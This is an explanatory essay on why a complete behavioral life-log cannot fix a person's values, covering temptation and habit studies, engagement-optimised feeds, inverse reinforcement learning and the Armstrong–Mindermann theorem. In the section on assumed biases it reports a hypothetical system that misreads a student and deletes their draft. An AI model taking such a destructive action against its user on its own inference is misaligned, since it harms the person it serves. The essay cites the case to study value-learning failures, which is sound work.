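An assistant that ignored the pattern could wrongly conclude that walking makes Ana unhappy. Suppose she walks mainly on bad days, when her mood starts at 30 and the walk raises it to 45. On video days, her mood starts at 60 and stays there. Her average mood is therefore lower on walking days, even though walking improves it. The number of walks she took in a year would also depend on how many bad days she had. Her choices need not be mistakes, because it can be sensible to want different things in different moods.

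### Temptation

Some choices go against what the person is trying to do at the time. For *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, carried a handheld device for a week. Seven times a day, they reported whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour. If so, they said how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

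They reported 7,827 desires, and 47% of these conflicted at least mildly with another goal. People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they did not resist and 17% of those they did. Out of every 100 desires, these rates give roughly the following numbers:

| | Acted on | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to resist | 7 | 35 |
| Did not try to resist | 40 | 18 |

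A log of behavior would mostly capture the 47 desires that people acted on, including about one in seven that they had tried to resist. The other 53 would leave little trace. People had resisted 35 of them but would apparently have been content to act on the other 18, and may only have lacked the opportunity. If Ana never orders dessert, her log would not show whether she dislikes it, resists it or eats at places that don't serve it.

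Behavior was also a poor guide to how strong a desire was. When people did not resist, they were no more likely to act on a strong desire than on a weak one. When they did resist, their chance of giving in rose from 11% for the weakest desires to 26% for those they rated irresistible.

*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) breaks down the same data by type of desire. People failed most often at resisting media use, a category that includes checking email and social networks. They gave in to 42% of the media desires they tried to resist. Devices record this behavior in the most detail, so the most detailed part of a log may also be one of the least reliable guides to what its owner wants.

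An attempt to resist a desire shows that two aims were in conflict, but not which one the person would endorse, so an assistant shouldn't always side with resistance. Desires for sleep and leisure conflicted most with other goals, and someone who fights off sleep to finish a report may later decide that sleeping would have been better. People also often failed when they tried to resist working.

The circumstances of a choice can help an assistant decide how much weight to give it. Trying to resist a desire usually lowered the chance of acting on it by about 50 percentage points, but by only 11 points when people had drunk heavily. People were also more likely to act on a desire when others around them were already doing so. With a record of what Ana drank and who she was with, an assistant would have some reason to put less weight on what she bought at one in the morning.

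### Habit

A habit is something a person does because a familiar setting triggers it, whether or not they currently want the result. In a 2011 experiment, the psychologists David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave moviegoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the movies ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they did not like the stale popcorn. An observer who measured only how much they ate would have concluded that they valued both equally.

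Habits can also serve a person's considered aims. In the Würzburg study, people with high self-control reported weaker desires, fewer conflicts and fewer attempts to resist, but they were no better at resisting temptation. Hofmann and colleagues connect this with an earlier meta-analysis, which suggested that self-control works more through good routines than through resisting individual temptations. *Beyond Resistance* (2026) also rejects the idea that self-controlled people are unusually disciplined at resisting temptation, and describes a study in which they ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that required self-control.

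Ana's automatic run every Tuesday may therefore reflect a decision she made years ago and still stands by, while her automatic scrolling in bed may reflect no decision. Both are frequent and regular, and neither seems to involve a struggle. The log is more informative when something interrupts the habit. If Ana looks for another route after roadworks close her usual one, she probably wants the run. If her phone breaks and she is relieved to go without it for a week, the scrolling was probably just routine.

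### Wanting without liking

People can feel strongly drawn to something that gives them little pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pull toward a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking", and has shown in animals that one can change without the other. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly than other mice but did not seem to enjoy it more.

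Evidence from people is mainly about wanting. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs*, a handbook chapter on desire, describes a study in which researchers scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of food. Those with more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in wanting, reported stronger desires for food in daily life. In another study, this region's responses to pictures of food and sex predicted weight gain and sexual activity six months later. Both studies measured desire or behavior, so they don't show how much people enjoyed what they got.

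Wanting depends heavily on cues, and phones supply many of them. If Ana picks up her phone 80 times a day because it buzzes, a count of pickups would place the phone among the things she values most. Asking her how she felt just after putting it down could show whether she enjoyed using it. Even if she didn't, the wanting would be real, and she might sincerely describe it as a preference.

### Aims other than feeling good

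The explanations so far are all consistent with people trying to feel good and sometimes failing. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would choose what they expected to make them happiest. They gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

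The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. The mismatches mostly ran in one direction, as these results from students at Cornell University show:

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting career or practical one | 35% | 3% |
| Thanksgiving with family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
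| Apple or orange | 3% | 2% |

Careless answers would produce mismatches about equally often in both directions, as happened with the fruit scenario that Benjamin and colleagues included as a check. But in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favored money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. The answers matched least often in scenarios that students considered typical of the important decisions in their lives, where an assistant's mistakes would do the most harm.

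The researchers asked some students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of choice, but they also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Duty had less influence than one might expect. When patients in a Denver waiting room compared a concert with a duty, 12% would have gone to the concert although they expected to be happier doing the duty, while only 7% would have done the duty although they expected to be happier at the concert.

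The choices were hypothetical, and people predicted their happiness rather than experiencing it. There is also disagreement about what the mismatches mean. The behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee has argued that people often give too much weight to considerations that seem rational, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. On that view, many of the students who chose the practical career made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues' results could also mean that the students knew they were giving up some happiness and thought it worthwhile. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists are instead misinterpreting what people want.

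Culture may also matter. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of the people studied would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, but that the ideal level of happiness varied between cultures and tended to be highest in "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) ones. An assistant that treated every choice that led to less happiness as an error would therefore suit some users better than others.

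One remedy is to ask people about meaning as well as pleasure. Kreiss and Schnell (2022), in *Have a good day!*, prompted 62 students five times a day for a week to rate how pleasant and how meaningful their current activity was. With ratings like these, an assistant could recognize that Ana's visits to her father are hard but important to her, and would not try to cut them.

### Which divergences are mistakes?

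One reasonable test of whether a choice was a mistake is whether the person would have chosen differently if they had remembered accurately, known how each option would feel and been able to do what they intended. By this test, Ana made a mistake if she picked the resort only for pleasure and misremembered most of the week. A student who took the practical career to support their parents, knowing the sacrifice involved, did not make a mistake. Giving in to temptation is often a mistake by this test, and following a habit may or may not be.

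Ana's Saturdays are a harder case. The video has the higher total utility, so her choice agrees with her feelings and conflicts with what she says. If her only aim is to feel good over the four hours, she is choosing well and has no reason to regret it. If she also wants to be fit or spend time outdoors, the choice may be a lapse.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked some respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and the same question could help Ana's assistant. If she said the video, the assistant could stop looking for a hidden problem. If she said the walk, it would have some evidence of a gap between her aims and her behavior, but not of the cause.

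### A model of a feed that is hard to leave

Media feeds are the best-studied case of machines that learn from people's choices. Platforms predict what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and show more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

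Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead. The user watches a series of items, such as short videos, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
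- p is the probability that system 1 wants another item, in which case the user watches it before system 2 can intervene.

While system 2 is interested, the user watches 1/(1 - q) items on average and gains v - W from each. After system 2 has had enough, system 1 keeps the user watching for another p/(1 - p) items on average. These are worth nothing to system 2 and cost W each in lost time. Adding the two periods gives

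session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

value to the user = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The formulas then give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
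| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see the same improvement, from five items to nine, in the second and third rows, even though one change nearly doubles the value to the user and the other removes most of it. If the platform kept making the feed harder to leave, sessions would grow to ten items and be worth nothing to the user. Any further increase would make the user quit, and the platform would see its most engaged users leave without apparent warning.

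An assistant shouldn't necessarily remove everything tempting, because the content that appeals to impulse may also be better. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1, with q still at 0.8. The user then does best when p is about 0.55, where sessions last about six items and are worth 6.5, compared with 5 for the original feed. Sessions are longest, at more than 14 items, when p is about 0.9, but those sessions are worth nothing.

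Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is run only to benefit its users, so the problem does not depend on greed or advertising. They point out that a browser plug-in working on the user's behalf would have the same difficulty if it had only behavioral data. The same is true of a personal assistant. A life-log covers more than a single app, and might show that Ana avoided a site for two weeks, then spent three hours on it in one evening. In their model, that pattern is typical of content that is hard to leave.

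The model assumes, without proving it, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Everything the model implies about users' welfare depends on that assumption.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Randomized experiments by Twitter (now X) had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranked feed than with a chronological one, so by revealed preference the ranked feed was better. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users agreed, using 806 Americans recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether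 they wanted to see more like them.

Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made users feel worse about that side. The chronological feed already reflected users' decisions about whom to follow, so these differences come from the ranking. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked.

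The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers reported more of all four emotions. An assistant that looked only for signs of enjoyment would have found them and missed the rise in anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed, but it may have shown people more opinions they already agreed with. The ratings also have limits, because people filling in a survey may describe the reader they would like to be, and because they judged each tweet soon after reading it rather than considering what part the site should play in their lives.

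Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, identified the basic human values expressed in posts shown to 715 American users of X and examined which posts the ranked feed promoted. They link the feed's misalignment with users' stated values to tensions in users' engagement. If they are right, predicting clicks more accurately would not fix the problem, because the conflict is already present in what people click on.

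## Why a complete record of behavior does not fix a person's values

Even a perfect record of a person's behavior is consistent with every possible set of values, unless the observer adds assumptions about how the person turns values into actions. A life-log could cover most of the day, while a platform records only what its users do on one site, but the extra evidence does not remove the need for those assumptions.

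### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, reverses this by searching for a reward function that would explain given behavior. Economists work on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at very similar mathematics.

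Both describe the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard formula for a policy is

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where the sum covers every available action b. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including whatever it is likely to lead to later, and σ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices. If σ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best action. If it is very large, they choose almost at random. The observer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

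Inferring values from behavior can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Travelers usually know where they want to go and are fairly good at getting there, so treating their choices as roughly rational does little harm.

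Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, however much data there is, behavior reveals rewards only up to "shaping", which moves reward from one moment to another. Suppose Ana values reaching the summit at 5 points. Another reward function gives her 3 points for reaching the trail, 2 more for reaching the summit, and -3 for turning back. If she doesn't discount later rewards, every outing has the same total under both functions, so she would behave the same way under either. An assistant could still plan her Saturdays correctly, but it could not tell from her choices which part of the walk she valued.

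### Two explanations of ten Saturdays

The ambiguity is much worse if the observer doesn't know how Ana plans. With two options and σ set to 1, the formula above becomes a logistic choice model:

log-odds of choosing video = value of video - value of walk + c

Here c is any extra obstacle to walking that affects Ana's choice but that she would not endorse as a reason to stay home. She picks the video on 8 Saturdays out of 10, so the log-odds of her choosing it are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

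If she errs only at random, c is zero and the video is worth 1.39 points more to her. But suppose that getting started costs the walk 3 points, because she has to find her boots and drive to the hill, and she considers this a silly reason not to go. Then the walk is worth 1.61 points more. Each row of this table fits her record equally well:

| Cost of getting started that she doesn't endorse | What the same record implies |
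|---|---|
| 0 | Video is worth 1.39 more |
| 1 | Video is worth 0.39 more |
| 2 | Walk is worth 0.61 more |
| 3 | Walk is worth 1.61 more |

These points measure value relative to the randomness in her choices, so they are not points on her mood slider.

Observing more Saturdays would not separate the explanations. It would reduce the standard error of the log-odds from about 0.79 after 10 Saturdays to about 0.08 after 1,000, or 19 years. The assistant would then have a precise estimate of the sum of the terms, 1.39, but still would not know how much of it is value and how much is the effort of getting started.

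The assistant can interpret the effect of a change in circumstances only if it knows what changed. Suppose a friend sometimes collects Ana from her door, which removes any cost of getting started. If the walk is worth 1.61 points more to her than the video, she should choose the video on only 17% of those Saturdays. If there was never a starting cost, she should still choose it on 80%. But the friend's company might have added 3 points to the value of the walk, and then she would choose the video on 17% of those Saturdays even if there was never a starting cost.

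Even the random part of the model has more than one interpretation. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume people always make the best choice, based partly on things the observer can't see. On that view, Ana made no errors and preferred to walk on two of the ten Saturdays.

Knowing everything that went through Ana's mind would not be enough either. If she thought the effort of getting started was a good reason to stay at home, the 3 points would be part of the walk's value to her, and the video would be the better choice. So two observers could agree on exactly what stopped her and still disagree about whether it was a mistake.

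### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if

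p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer would reveal nothing new. The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything Ana does.

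This ambiguity could lead an assistant to serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because the person's behavior rules out none.

Scientists usually deal with too many possible explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that some very simple pairs are absurd. Applied to Ana, three of them are:

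- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behavior regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- She values doing anything else, and always takes the least rewarding action.

These pairs are short because they can all be built from her policy. Any program that describes a compatible pair can be made to produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into any one of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

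A realistic pair would also have to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic pair longer than the absurd ones. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person over time.

Another problem arises whether or not the conjecture is true. The correct pair has a counterpart with a reversed reward function, which treats good outcomes as bad, and a reversed planner, which seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. This reversed pair produces the same behavior, and its description is hardly any longer. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Ana is pursuing what she wants or systematically avoiding it.

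The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that gave the correct pair a one-letter name, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

People often work out what others want, and agree about it, even though behavior alone doesn't determine values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. Value learning is still possible, but someone has to supply these assumptions because the record doesn't contain them.

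### Why unlimited data would not help

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining an easier version of the task, in which an AI system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem "wide open".

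For Ana, the table would include every Saturday she could face and her answer to every question anyone could ask her, which is more than any life-log could contain. Even with this table, a system that imitated her perfectly would still choose the video on 8 Saturdays out of 10. To make better choices than Ana does, it needs to know which parts of her behavior are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair".

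Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this does not help separate good decisions from bad ones. Christiano thinks simple models of human error can be good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. There may also be no definite answer to what a person values. If scientists asked what the human brain is optimizing, the most principled answer might be reproductive success, which no one wants a personal assistant to pursue.

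*Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposes a model that might come to share its subject's mental processes. Researchers could look inside such a model of Ana for evidence that her behavior does not provide, but they would still have to decide which process represented her values, such as the one behind wanting or the one behind liking.

### Assuming a known bias

One way around the theorem is to assume that people make particular kinds of mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to rewards that are close in time. A reward that arrives after a delay of d has its value multiplied by

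1 / (1 + kd)

where k is the strength of the effect. If k is 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, their values are 3.2 and 3.4, and the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the day comes, they change their mind.

Evans and colleagues tested this model on an imaginary person walking through a small town to find lunch. In three episodes, the person ate at a donut store twice and a vegetarian café once. One of the times they ate donuts, they had been heading for the café but had to pass the donut store on the way. When they ate at the café, they had taken a longer route that avoided the store. A model that allowed only for random errors indicated that the person preferred donuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café.

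The researchers compared this with the judgments of 50 people, 54% of whom thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. Because the person was imaginary, the test could only show that the model interpreted the behavior much as people do, not that either interpretation was right.

The method works only if its list of biases includes the right one, and we may not be able to tell from the data which bias is at work. On Fridays Ana expects to enjoy the walk more than the video, but on Saturdays she usually picks the video. Hyperbolic discounting would explain this, in which case the assistant should probably help her get out of the house. But she may instead be overestimating the walk on Fridays because she pictures only the view from the top. If so, she may be correcting that mistake on Saturdays, and the assistant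 should leave her alone.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

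If the observer knows the bias, though, biased behavior can reveal more than rational behavior would. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with a person who can reach rewards only by passing close to a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior does not show which reward they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

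### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and producing a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to this method too, so they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward function was already known for some of the tasks or that the person was close to rational.

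The researchers tested the method on 12 simulated people moving around small grid worlds. Some were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and half of them also made random errors. The researchers then measured how much reward a system could earn for each person by acting on the reward function it had inferred.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
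|---|---|
| Assume the person is fully rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the person makes only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than a conventional algorithm. For the fully rational person, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, about ten points more than the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases, although better neural planners might change that.

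The last row supports Christiano's argument. Without the rational starting point, the system was better at predicting what people would do, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the fully rational person's actions on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the version with the starting point. Developers who judged an assistant by how well it predicted its user could likewise choose one that was wrong about the user's values.

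The assumptions are also hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Somebody would have to know what Ana wanted in thousands of past decisions, or at least be confident that she was close to rational. Her intentions may be obvious when she plays chess or looks for the cheapest train ticket. But as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks, so her mistakes at chess might not explain how she spends her Saturdays.

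### How small errors in the planner matter

An assistant could rely on an imperfect planner if small errors in the planner caused only small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) worked out how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

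In simulations by Shah and colleagues, a system that assumed people were fully rational earned 87.3% of the maximum reward when that was true, but 8.5% when an otherwise rational person made random errors.

In Ana's case, the critical value for the cost of getting started is 1.39. An assistant that estimates the cost at 1.3 will recommend the video, and one that estimates it at 1.5 will recommend the walk. Near 1.39, the two options are worth almost the same, so a mistake does little harm. But if the true cost is 3 and the assistant assumes it is zero, Ana loses 1.61 points every time the assistant chooses the video for her.

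Researchers are still making planner models more realistic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, which matters for a log that covers years. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) concerns people who look further ahead in some situations than in others. Models like these should reduce some errors, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of behavior will ever be free of error.

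A behavioral record also leaves a person's beliefs uncertain. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's behavior does not fully determine its model of the world. If Ana stays home because she wrongly thinks the path is closed, her assistant should tell her the path is open, whatever it has concluded about her values.

### Relying on a language model's knowledge of people

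Language models are another possible source of normative assumptions. Their training text is full of people explaining themselves and judging one another, so it probably contains many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. Given Ana's log, a language model might produce the same interpretation a friend would, that she likes walking but finds it hard to get started, and would be very unlikely to produce the interpretation that she is trying to have a bad weekend.

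This approach assumes that the model has learned how people behave, and that common judgments about mistakes are correct for this user. Both assumptions are doubtful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) cites a study by Liu, Geng and colleagues titled *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*. A model with that fault would put too little weight on the effort of getting started, and so conclude too quickly that Ana prefers video.

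The second assumption would be a problem even for a model that predicted people perfectly. If cultures disagree about what is rational, a model has to apply somebody's standard. Many writers praise fresh air and disapprove of lounging on the sofa, and a model that had absorbed their attitude might call Ana's choice a lapse when she was happy with it. Experiments can test whether language models describe individual users accurately, but accuracy alone would not settle which standard to use.

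### Combining several signals

So far the assistant has mostly relied on choices, but a life-log also contains remarks, ratings and corrections. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a way to treat all of these as evidence about one reward function. It models each signal as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options explicitly. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. If the shortest route crosses a carpet that nobody has ever walked on, people have probably chosen to go around it.

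The probability of observing signals c₁ to cₙ, given reward function r, is

P(c₁, ..., cₙ | r) = ∏ᵢ [ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c))) ]

The sum covers every option c the person had for signal i. The function ψᵢ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, maps each option to the behavior or outcome it represents. The number βᵢ measures how reliably the person chooses options with higher rewards. The assistant multiplies the result by the probability it gave r beforehand, then rescales so that the probabilities of all reward functions add to 1.

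*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same approach to model six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. But somebody still has to choose the options, the grounding and the reliability of each signal, or estimate them using further assumptions, because the formula does not supply them.

Ana's remark "I wish I had walked" shows how much depends on them. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she values the walk more. It assumes she would make the remark with probability 0.8 if she did and 0.3 if she didn't. The probability that she values the walk more then rises to

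0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

But people also say such things out of guilt or to make conversation. If Ana would make the remark with probability 0.7 even when she preferred the video, the result is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or only 53%. The log contains the same words in both cases, so the conclusions differ only because of what we assume those words mean.

The formula also assumes that the signals are independent given the reward function. If Ana makes the remark on five Saturdays and the assistant treats each one as fresh evidence, the probability rises from 73% after the first remark to over 99% after the fifth, using the first set of figures. If she is only repeating a habitual complaint, the last four remarks add nothing, and the probability should stay at 73%. Treating her fond review and repeat booking as independent would be the same error, because both came from her memory of one evening.

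Her choices do not help the assistant decide between the two explanations in the earlier example. Both give a probability of 0.8 that she picks the video on any Saturday, so ten Saturdays of choices do not change the odds between them. But suppose the assistant assumes that she has no difficulty getting started. It then compares a preference of 1.39 points for the video with one of 1.61 points for the walk. Her ten choices now favor the video by about 16,000 to 1, while her remark favors the walk by less than 3 to 1, so the assumption would lead the assistant to ignore her remark.

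Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the system may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. A more basic difficulty with using the formula on a life-log is that the formula treats every signal as evidence about the same reward function. Ana's mood ratings may concern how the afternoon felt, while her wish to walk more may concern the life she wants to lead. Adding the two would produce a number that might not describe either.

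### Repetitive days and well-chosen questions

Gwern also objects to passive logs because daily life is too repetitive. People spend little time in unusual situations, answering strange hypothetical questions, or examining their own preferences, so a log soon stops revealing much about what they care about most deeply. *Guardian Angels* calls this a "curse of exploration". A commenter on *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* similarly complains that most video contains so little information that a text description could replace it.

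Suppose an assistant has to estimate how long Ana would drive for a good walk, somewhere between 0 and 128 minutes. If every hill in her log is 15 minutes away, another hundred walks there will show only that she accepts a 15-minute drive. But seven yes-or-no questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow the answer to a one-minute range, provided she answered accurately.

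Jeon and colleagues give a formula for choosing what to ask. The assistant calculates how much information about the reward function each possible observation is expected to provide, then picks the most informative one. This information can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most useful kind of feedback at first, when the system had little information about the reward function, and comparisons became more useful later.

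The table applies this formula to the two explanations of Ana's Saturdays, starting from even odds. In the first explanation, the video is worth 1.39 more than the walk. In the second, the walk is worth 1.61 more, but starting it carries a penalty of 3.

| Next observation | Probability if video is worth more | Probability if walk is worth more | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks video on an ordinary Saturday | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 bits |
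| She says she wishes she had walked, and rarely says so without meaning it | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.19 bits |
| She says so, but often says it anyway | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.01 bits |
| She picks video although a friend has come to collect her | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.31 bits |

Ordinary Saturdays add no information about Ana's values, however many the log contains. The friend's visit is the most informative event, but the figure of 0.31 assumes that the visit removes the effort of getting started and adds no value of its own. A long log may include a few such events by chance, as when roadworks interrupt a habit, and an assistant should give those more weight than another hundred normal days. The assistant could also create such an event by offering to pack Ana's bag and book a taxi to the hill.

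*Guardian Angels* expects asking users questions to be efficient, partly because people may not differ in very complicated ways. Gwern suggests that the main differences in personality and moral values might take only a few kilobits to describe, far less than a day of video. The difficulty is identifying that information. In one of Gwern's methods, a language model generates many possible questions, writes several answers the user might give to each, and then selects the most interesting question.

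Asking Ana questions is a good remedy for repetitive data, but the theorem still applies because her answers are also behavior. Christiano's imaginary table already included her answer to every possible question. The assistant still needs a planner for her answers that describes how tiredness, politeness or a leading question affects what she says.

*Guardian Angels* largely settles this by assumption. It uses the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning setting and treats the user as an oracle whose answers define the correct reward function. In Ana's case, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 would become 1 and 0. A single "I wish I had walked" would then move the assistant from even odds to certainty, even if she said it only to be polite to a friend who had invited her.

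## What AI systems can infer from dense personal records

An assistant that learns from a life-log has to infer how its user feels and what they are trying to achieve, whatever assumptions it starts from. Researchers can check both inferences against people's self-reports, and several groups did so in 2026 using records much richer than a list of choices.

### Reading feelings from glasses, watches and a ring

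For *EgoIntrospect*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 people for about three hours each as they went about their day. Participants wore glasses that filmed what they saw and tracked their eyes, an Apple Watch, a second watch that measured heart signals and sweat, and a sensor ring. Afterwards they labeled their own recordings. The researchers turned the labels from 15 participants into multiple-choice questions and gave them to 21 AI models.

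For the simplest question about feelings, a model received a three-minute clip and chose one of nine emotions, such as joy, stress or relaxation. For a harder one, it received four clips from the same wearer and chose the one in which the wearer had felt an emotion most or least strongly. Other questions were about what the wearer wanted from an assistant or would remember.

| Task | Guessing, or always giving one answer | Best model | Human annotators |
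|---|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion | 35% (always "joy") | 62% | 79% |
| Pick the strongest or weakest of four feelings | 25% | 56% | 60% |
| Say whether the wearer wanted to record the moment | 66% (always "no") | 68% | 77% |
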